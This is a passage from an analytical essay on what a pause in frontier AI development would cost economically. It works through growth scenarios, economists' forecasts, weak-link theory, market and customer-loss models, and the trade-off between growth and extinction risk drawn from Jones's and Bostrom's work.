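| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
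| Rise in productivity when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

For the substantial scenario, the third step gives

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent

The 0.45 is the 57 percent productivity gain expressed as a logarithm, which keeps large gains from inflating the result. The full model gives these results:

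| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

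Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. This is evidence of what the public expects, not of what AI will do. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it.

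In the substantial scenario, a 13.8 percent larger capital stock accounts for roughly two-thirds of the GDP gain, which is a reason to prefer the TFP figures when estimating the cost of a pause. The GDP gain also depends on how readily the economy can supply capital. In the extreme scenario, the gain is 32 percent, but changing this assumption alone can move it to anywhere between 21 and 43 percent.

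In the extreme scenario, almost all of the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than without AI. Workers' total income hardly changes. Cognitive workers who keep their jobs earn 11.5 percent less than without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher because labor there has become scarce. A pause that prevented this outcome would benefit office workers, at least at first, but leave electricians and shareholders worse off.

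The model leaves out capable robots, recessions and catastrophes, and it includes only a small effect of AI on research. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, partly because physical work in laboratories still takes time. Korinek and colleagues call this figure a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer told Anthropic that the model may underestimate how much AI will speed up technological progress. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

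### Subtracting one scenario from another

GDP in 2030 is 6.7 points higher in the substantial scenario than in the modest one, a difference of $2.2 trillion a year in Anthropic's figures ($36.3 trillion versus $34.1 trillion, at 2025 prices). The extreme scenario adds another $8.1 trillion.

These differences do not measure the value of better models alone, because people also use AI more often in the faster scenarios. The model's simple formula separates the two. TFP rises by 0.7 percent in the modest scenario and 3.2 percent in the substantial one, a gap of 2.5 points. Suppose AI became as capable as in the substantial scenario but people used it only as often as in the modest one:

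0.60 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.016, or 1.6 percent

Better AI would then account for 0.9 of the 2.5 points. If people were already using AI as often as in the substantial scenario, the same improvement would add 1.8 points, because each advance would reach twice as much work. Better models therefore account for 36 to 71 percent of the gap, depending on how widely AI is already used. A pause would cost more in an economy that uses AI widely, which complicates the common argument that countries should focus on adoption during a pause because better models can wait.

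### What economists forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared possible futures by surveying economists and other groups for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, written for general readers, lists the participants as 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

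Participants gave forecasts for three versions of the year 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, write a literature review as well as a good PhD student, and unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
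- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The descriptions did not include how many firms would use AI, so each participant also had to judge the speed of adoption.

On average, economists gave a 39 percent chance that progress would be closest to the slow scenario, 47 percent to the moderate one, and 14 percent to the rapid one. Taking all three scenarios into account, the median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, about half a point more than the usual government and private forecasts for the next several years. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund, wrote that AI could add a similar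 amount to world economic growth, around half a percentage point a year over the next decade.

The median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year if AI progress is rapid, and the figure for all the experts combined is around 4 percent. Growth of 3.5 instead of 2.5 percent would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050.

The economists were also very uncertain. Under rapid progress, they gave growth in 2050 an 80 percent chance of falling between 1 and 7 percent. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run is over what highly capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it will arrive. Two people could therefore agree about the speed of AI progress and still disagree about what a pause would cost.

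### Rapid progress minus slow progress

The headline comparison is between rapid progress and what economists expect overall, which already gives some weight to rapid progress. To compare rapid with slow progress, one can infer a figure for slow progress from the probabilities. If the overall forecast is a weighted average of the three cases, then

0.39 × slow + 0.47 × moderate + 0.14 × 3.5 = 2.5

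If growth under moderate progress is halfway between growth under slow and rapid progress, it is about 2.7 percent a year, and growth under slow progress is about 1.9 percent. Growth would then be about 1.6 percentage points a year higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. These figures are approximate because the calculation mixes medians with average probabilities, but 1.9 percent is close to the usual forecasts that assume little effect from AI.

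The 1.6 points reflect both better AI and other differences between the two futures, including a smaller workforce in the rapid one. Economists expect labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall in that future from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, and they attribute about half of the drop to AI. A smaller workforce holds GDP down, so output per hour rises by more than the growth figures suggest. The economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, in which case many people might gain little from the additional output.

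A participant asked to imagine rapid progress may also assume the conditions that would make it possible, such as cheap energy, heavy investment and no war that cuts off the supply of chips. Those conditions would raise growth even if AI stayed the same. This is a general problem with using such forecasts to judge a policy. They show what people expect if progress happens to be rapid, but a pause would slow progress while leaving most other conditions unchanged.

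Some economists also mentioned war, social collapse and existential risk when explaining their forecasts, especially those for rapid progress. To the extent that these fears lowered their growth forecasts, the 1.6 points already account for some of the harm. A supporter of a pause who subtracts the expected harm from this figure would count part of it twice.

The slow-progress scenario also differs from a pause because models keep improving in it. Its description of 2030 is modest even by the standards of 2026. Moll and Imas, who are skeptical of extreme growth forecasts, wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026) that an explosion in AI's capabilities was already happening. A pause that began in 2027 could leave the country with better AI than the slow scenario has in 2030.

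### The case for double-digit growth

Many people in the AI industry expect far more than 3.5 percent. Moll and Imas quote Amodei's suggestion that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, and another writer's prediction of 30 percent or more. US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year on average since 1870, so either rate would be far above the historical trend.

Economic theory does allow it. Normally, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many people to work with them. If capital earns 40 percent of income and a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by about 32 percent (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). If machines can also do the work of the people, doubling the machines doubles output. The country can invest part of the extra output in still more machines, and the growth rate becomes

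growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − wear and tear

Suppose the country invests 30 percent of its output, each dollar of capital produces 60 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.30 × 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.13, or 13 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' model, a dollar of capital supports only about 29 cents of output today, which would put growth below 4 percent by the same formula. In this simple case, replacing workers therefore leads to double-digit growth only if the new machines are also much more productive than today's capital or keep getting better.

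Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a more elaborate simulation of this feedback. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms. More computing power for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more computing power for running AI adds "digital workers" to each task. Output rises, and part of it goes back into AI. Users can change the assumptions, including how hard it is to build factories quickly and how much tasks depend on each other. They can also include a fixed supply of natural resources or land, which could slow growth even after AI has automated most work.

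GATE can show which assumptions lead to very fast growth, but not whether they are true. Its developers acknowledge that they reduce algorithmic progress to a single dimension and leave out the supply of training data. They also assume that one planner directs all investment to maximize people's long-run consumption, and the basic version gives the planner perfect knowledge of what AI will be able to do. Real investors lack that knowledge and have other aims. But the developers also omit productivity growth from sources other than AI, which would make the model's estimate of total growth too low.

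Matthew Barnett, who opposes a pause, bases an argument about its cost on this kind of growth model. Supporters of a pause often say they favor technology in general and make a single exception for AI. Barnett replies that this exception will become less credible as AI accounts for more of all growth. If AI eventually drives nearly all innovation, halting it would be almost the same as halting technology. He compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most later ones would depend on it.

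In all of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, growth without AI is 2 percent. By 2030, AI supplies 17 percent of growth in the modest scenario (0.4 of 2.4 points), 63 percent in the substantial one and 87 percent in the extreme one. A pause in 2030 would therefore affect the main source of growth in the two faster scenarios, though some of that growth would continue because it comes from wider use of existing models. Existing AI might also be good enough to run useful robots, which manufacturers could keep improving. How much they could improve them would depend on the design of the pause. Developers train robots partly in computer simulations, so a rule that limited the supply of AI chips would slow robotics too.

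Barnett argues that the cost of a pause rises over time. If he is right, a pause of a given length would reduce growth less in 2027 than in 2035, so people who want a pause at some point have a reason to want it early. His argument is a much stronger objection to a halt of several decades, which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues might bring, than to a two-year pause.

### The case against it

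Moll and Imas accept that AI will become extremely capable but consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, which would already be extraordinary. At 16.6 percent a year, people would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

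They argue that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy, not just in software and offices.
2. People keep spending most of their money on the things that AI can make cheaply, and not on land, personal care or other things that stay scarce.
3. Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy a large amount of economic value.
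5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

Automation itself could cause the third condition to fail. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that automation on a huge scale would raise the share of output that goes into investment. Consumers would then buy a smaller share, and AI developers could earn too little from new products to justify inventing them.

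Moll has bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win if US GDP per person grows by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At those odds, MacAskill's side comes out ahead on average if the chance of 15 percent growth in at least one year is above 20 percent. MacAskill could therefore take the bet while thinking such growth unlikely. A win for Moll would not prove that AI had little effect, since the economy could grow by 10 percent every year without reaching the threshold.

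Moll and Imas call annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. That is a gain of 2 to 3 percentage points a year over ordinary growth of 2 percent, roughly 20 times the gain Acemoglu expects for GDP. Even if they are cited as skeptics, their baseline does not suggest that they think a pause would be cheap.

### Weak links

Bottlenecks like those in programming could also keep brilliant AI from producing more than moderate growth in the whole economy. Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They also call the idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

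Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a formula of the same family as the one Demirer and colleagues fitted to programmers' work. For two tasks and a moderate degree of dependence (an elasticity of 0.5, as in the Anthropic Institute's model), it simplifies to

output = 1 ÷ (1/A + 1/B)

Here A and B are the amounts done of each task. Suppose a clinic has to diagnose patients (A) and care for them in person (B), and does 100 units of each. Its output is 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50. If AI makes diagnosis ten times as productive, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01) = 91. The table extends the example and adds a case in which the tasks depend more strongly on each other (an elasticity of 0.2).

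| Diagnosis multiplied by | Rise in output, moderate dependence | Rise in output, strong dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| No limit | 100% | 19% |

Going from 10 to 100 times as much diagnosis adds little, because the clinic still has the same amount of personal care. The clinic could do better by moving staff from diagnosis to care. If all of them moved and care doubled, the upper limit in the moderate case would rise from 100 to 200. After that, output could grow only as fast as care did, until machines could provide care too.

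The last column matches a calculation by Jones in a 2026 journal article. As *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains, he found that replacing all cognitive labor, which he took to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. Similarly, software accounts for about 2 percent of the economy, so even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2 percent.

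Jones and Tonetti built weak links into a model of the whole economy and based its numbers on past automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075. If the entire economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth rises without limit, but not until around 2060. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply, puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case at 13 percent by 2040. The blogger thinks automation will come sooner than they assume, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent by then.

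Both sides accept that weak links matter, but they disagree about how quickly AI and robots will take over the remaining tasks. Past automation is a poor guide to that speed if AI can do work no earlier machine could. The historical numbers are also rough. Jones and Tonetti call their own measurement "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year.

Because of weak links, a pause would sacrifice little growth in the near term, just as faster coding adds little output when testing or review is the bottleneck. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because damage to one link, such as the financial system, can harm everything that depends on it. Over several decades, though, a halt could sacrifice a great deal of growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses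 had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving, 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. A frontier pause would not stop all automation, but a long one could keep AI from ever reaching the last weak links, where most of the gain is.

### From a gap between scenarios to the cost of a pause

In a slow-progress scenario, AI improves slowly for the whole period, so the gap with faster progress keeps widening. After a pause, models would start improving at their usual speed again. At the growth rates inferred from the survey, GDP would be 27 percent lower after 20 years of 1.9 percent annual growth than after 20 years of 3.5 percent. If growth were 1.9 percent for only one year and 3.5 percent after that, GDP would end up about 1.5 percent lower. Using the 20-year gap as the cost of a one-year pause would therefore overstate the loss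 by a factor of about 17.

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios don't specify a delay either, but their results imply a rough one. By the model's approximate formulas, AI's boost to GDP reaches 1.6 percent around spring 2027 in the substantial scenario and at the start of 2030 in the modest one. The $2.2 trillion gap is therefore about what the country would lose in 2030 if AI capability and adoption were both almost three years behind. The loss would be smaller if adoption stayed on schedule.

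The scenarios also don't show whether the economy would catch up after a pause. They end at the start of 2030, so even if Korinek and colleagues had included a pause from 2027 to 2029, they would have had only a year to observe any recovery. Applying their formula over a longer period would not answer the question either, because they choose the speed of AI progress themselves instead of deriving it from research and investment.

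Still, the formula can give a rough idea of what a long pause would remove. Suppose AI stopped improving in mid-2026 but people kept adopting it as fast as in the substantial scenario. The share of tasks that AI affects would stay at 14 percent and the gain on each at its starting value of 0.35:

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.012, or 1.2 percent

With the pause, the TFP gain by 2030 would be 1.2 percent instead of 3.2, so newer models would account for about 64 percent of the gain expected without a pause. That share is probably too high, because the 14 percent is based on what people were already using Claude for, and existing models can do other tasks that few people have tried. If existing models can help with 20 percent of tasks, the gain during the pause would be 1.7 percent, and newer models would account for 48 percent. These estimates assume that the pause lasts three and a half years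 and that the substantial scenario would have happened without it.

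## Models that estimate the cost of a pause directly

A few people have modeled a delay instead of different speeds of AI progress. An investor measures the cost in share prices and revenue, and an economist measures it in services that an AI company's customers would lose. Another economist and a philosopher compare the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction, so they count deaths as well as output.

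### A two-year pause and the stock market

In May 2026 an investor with large holdings in AI-related stocks modeled a two-year pause to decide how much to sell and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In the model, an international agency restricts the most powerful data centers from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI progress slows to a fifth of its usual speed. From 2030, regulators let AI improve at half the speed it would without regulation.

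In the model, annual GDP growth without the pause rises to 30 percent by 2040. The investor chose this number more to represent what financial markets might predict in 2028 than as a personal forecast. Most of the estimated loss depends on this growth rate, which skeptics of explosive growth such as Moll and Imas would reject.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls by 27.8 percent, or $20 trillion. A year later it is still 17.6 percent below its pre-pause level. AI companies also lose revenue worth about $112 trillion in present value, which counts later money for less than earlier money. The investor then varied the assumptions one at a time.

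| Assumption | Values tried | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | 1, 2 or 4 years | 27.5%, 27.8% or 29.6% |
| Part of AI's near-term value that needs new frontier training runs | 0.25, 0.5 or 0.8 | 22.2%, 27.8% or 31.2% |
| How central AI is to economic growth | 0.4, 0.7 or 0.95 | 22.5%, 27.8% or 31.8% |
| Speed of AI progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75%, 50% or 30% | 24.5%, 27.8% or 30.3% |

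A four-year pause lowers share prices by only 2.1 points more than a one-year pause, probably because investors react to the news that governments will restrict AI and keep restricting it, which is much the same whether the pause is short or long. The second row is close to the frontier share, and it changes the result by 9 points.

The yearly revenue figures show when the loss occurs.

| Year | AI revenue without a pause | AI revenue with a pause | Loss |
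|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $1.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.4 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.8 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| 2035 | $32 trillion | $7 trillion | $25 trillion |
| 2040 | $201 trillion | $26 trillion | $175 trillion |

The losses over the 13 years total $543 trillion before discounting. The two years of the pause account for $1.8 trillion of this, or 0.3 percent, while 2040 alone accounts for almost a third.

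Much of the later loss comes from the regulation that follows the pause. By 2029, revenue is half what it would have been without a pause. If it then grew at the same yearly rates as in that case, it would reach about $101 trillion in 2040 instead of $26 trillion, and the 13-year loss would be 40 percent smaller. The $112 trillion therefore includes the cost of at least a decade of slower progress as well as the two-year pause.

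Share prices and revenue do not measure welfare. A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to earn, so it leaves out what customers gain. If AI companies compete by cutting prices, their revenue and profits may fall while everyone who uses AI is better off.

Revenue also includes money that customers would otherwise have spent on something else. Suppose a firm replaces $1 million of bookkeeping with $300,000 of AI services. AI revenue rises by $300,000, but if the bookkeepers find equally productive work, the country's gain is closer to $700,000, minus anything lost in quality. If the same AI services replaced only $310,000 of bookkeeping, the firm would gain just $10,000, much less than the AI revenue.

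The investor also expects some of the fall in share prices to be temporary, because markets overreact at first as people become more fearful and those who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell. In this forecast, companies outside AI lose 12 percent of their value at once but are down by only 0.6 percent a year later. The money people lose by selling in the panic goes to those who buy from them.

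The results are also hard to reconcile. The model implies a loss of $840 trillion in the market value of AI companies, although the investor values the whole S&P 500 at $72 trillion before the pause. The estimate is more useful as a rough guide to how investors might react. A 28 percent fall could deepen the slump at the start of a pause, and the investor expects it to create moderate political pressure to weaken the rules.

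### What an AI company's customers would lose

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, looks at customers instead of shareholders. Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research (developing stronger models) and safety research. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

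Customers receive services worth

value per month = √(quality of the models × computing power used for customers)

Value grows with the square root of service, so four times as much service is worth only twice as much. Gan discounts the monthly values by 3 percent a year, adds them up, and compares the total with the value customers would have received at full speed.

The inputs are illustrative. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that model quality rises tenfold over the 18 months. Gan also assumes that, at full speed, 45 percent of computing power goes to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, where catastrophe means that humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan calls these numbers judgments rather than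 estimates.

Gan looks for policies that keep the monthly risk under a ceiling without delaying any level of capability by more than a year. In the policies below, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops its models at the original pace, which now takes a smaller share of its computing power because the total has grown.

| | Cautious policy | Cheaper policy |
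|---|---|---|
| Months with all computing power on safety research | 12 | 7.5 |
| Customers' share of computing power during development | 0% | 39% |
| Service value lost over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Service value lost over two years | 100% | 52% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 8% | 8% |

The two policies have the same 8 percent chance of catastrophe only because that figure assumes different conditions for each. Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The cautious policy keeps risk under the ceiling even if research is only 69 percent as productive as in Gan's central case, and its 8 percent risk is calculated for that situation. In the central case, its risk would be 2 percent. The cheaper policy stays under the ceiling only if research is at least as productive as in the central case. Customers therefore pay about three times as much to guard against safety research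 being less effective than that, and better evidence on its effectiveness could make a delay much cheaper.

The choice of period matters even more. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two years, because computing power and quality keep growing. Losing every service for two years would therefore cost only about 7 percent of the five-year total (1 ÷ 13.65). By the same arithmetic, the cheaper policy destroys half of AI's value to customers over two years but only 4 percent over five, so opponents and supporters can both quote Gan correctly while giving very different figures.

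The five-year losses are also small because capability stops rising once AI outperforms top experts. A delayed company eventually reaches the same level as one that never slowed down, and the loss ends. If AI kept improving after that point, the delayed company's customers could stay behind for much longer.

A bigger problem for the debate about pauses is that these policies take existing AI away from customers, which a frontier pause would not do. Gan's formula can also model a pause that gives customers more computing power. Suppose a company stops all research for the first 12 months and uses all its computing power for customers. Its services are at first worth 49 percent more than they would be without the pause (√(1 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 1.49). The advantage shrinks to about 6 percent by the end of the year, because models would have improved if research had continued.

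The company then resumes research with four times the computing power it had at the start and finishes only about five months late. By this calculation, customers lose about 2 percent of service value over five years and about 25 percent over two years. The pause would provide less protection than Gan's two policies because no computing power would go to safety research during it.

These percentages are shares of the value of AI services, not of GDP. If AI services were worth 2 percent of GDP over the five years, a 13 percent loss would be about 0.26 percent of GDP. If they were worth half of GDP, the same loss would be 6.5 percent. The model gives no basis for choosing between these figures, and it omits workers, prices and the time firms need to adopt AI.

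In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not delay any new models. In the main case, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent.

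Slowing capability research costs customers less only if they would gain little from its completion. A delay is expensive if the computing power used for development could serve customers afterward, and much less expensive if that equipment is unsuitable for serving them. The 13 and 4.1 percent figures leave out the possible gain from this freed computing power, because in the first paper customers go back to 45 percent of computing power after development ends.

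### How much risk is worth taking for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He uses the value of a statistical life to put the risk and the growth in the same units.

This value comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use a value of about $10 million when they judge safety rules. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life. Average annual spending on goods and services (consumption) is around $40,000 per person in Jones's calculation, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

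In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but could kill everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile if

growth from AI > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life

With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the right side is 1 × 6 = 6 percent, which is less than 10, so people should use AI. With a risk of 2 percent, it is 12 percent, which is more than 10, so they should stop immediately. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how sensitive the decision is to the level of risk.

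At a yearly risk of 1 percent, people should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The value of life rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less while death remains just as bad. How soon they should stop therefore depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

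If γ is 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption. It is 6 today and reaches 10 when c is 1.57.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Two people can therefore agree on how fast AI would make the economy grow and how dangerous AI is, and still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

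Jones's second model adds the possibility that AI lengthens life. People choose once between using AI, which carries an immediate, one-time risk of extinction, and never using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking if AI raises that rate to 10 percent or makes consumption infinite, and if it also halves death rates, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

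| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about 2 percentage points, while doubling life expectancy raises it by 24, because longer life does not lose value in the way extra consumption does. For people with these preferences, whether AI will cure diseases matters much more than whether it will bring 5 or 30 percent growth.

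The tables compare using AI with giving it up, but the same reasoning applies to a pause. A pause that permanently lowers consumption by a small percentage is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one sixth as many percentage points. In the illustration at the start, a two-year pause left output 1 percent lower for good. If consumption fell by the same 1 percent, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than about 0.17 percentage points (1 ÷ 6). For a loss this small, γ hardly matters, because people stay close to their present level of consumption. The pause must reduce the risk, though, for instance by giving safety researchers time to solve problems. Delaying the same risk by two years would be worth much less.

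### What people should pay for safety

A country can also reduce the risk from AI by spending money. The value of life implies that people should each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than GDP per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes in its baseline case that the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that maximum. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on safety.

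Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

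These results do not include any value for future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes in general.

The output lost in a pause can be treated as safety spending and compared with other uses of the same money. If a pause costs 1 percent of GDP a year, a supporter has to show that it lowers the risk at least as much as spending about $300 billion a year on safety research would. A pause in which nobody does useful safety work resembles the runs where spending was ineffective and the best amount to spend was zero. But safety research may need time more than money, and a larger budget could not provide that time.

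One objection is that the $10 million figure comes from decisions about small risks to individuals. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and Jones accepts that this view could lower the limit on acceptable risk. The figure also reflects American incomes. Someone in a poor country has more to gain from extra consumption and may reasonably accept more risk, so a pause that suits rich countries could be too cautious for poor ones.

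The first model also overstates what people would give up by stopping, because consumption in it does not grow at all without AI. Real economies would keep growing during a pause.

### Deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the effect of delay mainly in years of life. Bostrom is a philosopher who helped make extinction risk from AI widely discussed. He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

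In his simplest comparison, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second number is how long someone would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately, instead of never, then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400). If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent (1 − 40 ÷ 60).

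A pause is a choice between launching now and launching later, which Bostrom covers with a second formula:

best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of extinction from launching today, and m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. Safety work lowers the risk at rate r, which is −ln(1 − g) if the work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. When the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help.

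The formula compares two ways of dying. Someone who waits a year has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying before superintelligence arrives. If the risk is 20 percent and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, waiting lowers the risk by 2 points, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel. The formula gives these best delays in years:

| Chance of extinction if launched today | Safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
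|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

A two-year delay is therefore close to the best choice for someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks safety researchers could halve it each year. For someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, two years is too long at any of these speeds of safety work. Very fast safety work shortens the best delay because researchers finish sooner.

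Bostrom also argues that caring less about the distant future usually favors a longer wait, because centuries of extra life count for less, but can favor a shorter one if life after superintelligence would also be much better. He adds that people who are old or ill have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and healthy, so choosing a single best date for everyone overlooks a conflict of interest.

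Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers can study the system they intend to launch. The best plan in his models is often to develop that system quickly and then wait a few months or years before using it widely. These results support a short pause late in development more strongly than a pause in 2027, unless such a system exists by then.

Counting deaths also changes the estimated cost of delaying less powerful models. Suppose a new model would help researchers develop a drug that saves 50,000 Americans a year, and a pause delays the drug by a year. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $500 billion, or 1.7 percent of a $30 trillion GDP, although GDP might hardly change. If the patients are old and would gain ten years each, valuing each year of life at the $250,000 from Jones's calculation gives $125 billion instead.

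Multiplying 170,000 daily deaths by the number of days in a pause would still greatly overstate how many deaths the pause would cause. It would cause that many only if superintelligence would eventually prevent nearly all deaths and the pause delayed those cures by its full length. Bostrom notes that new treatments usually need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. He also doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates, and a pause on today's models might delay only AI of that kind.

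Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out the people who might be born later, whose lives extinction would also prevent. Those lives were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. Including them would probably justify a longer wait, since a few years' delay is short compared with the future that extinction would destroy.

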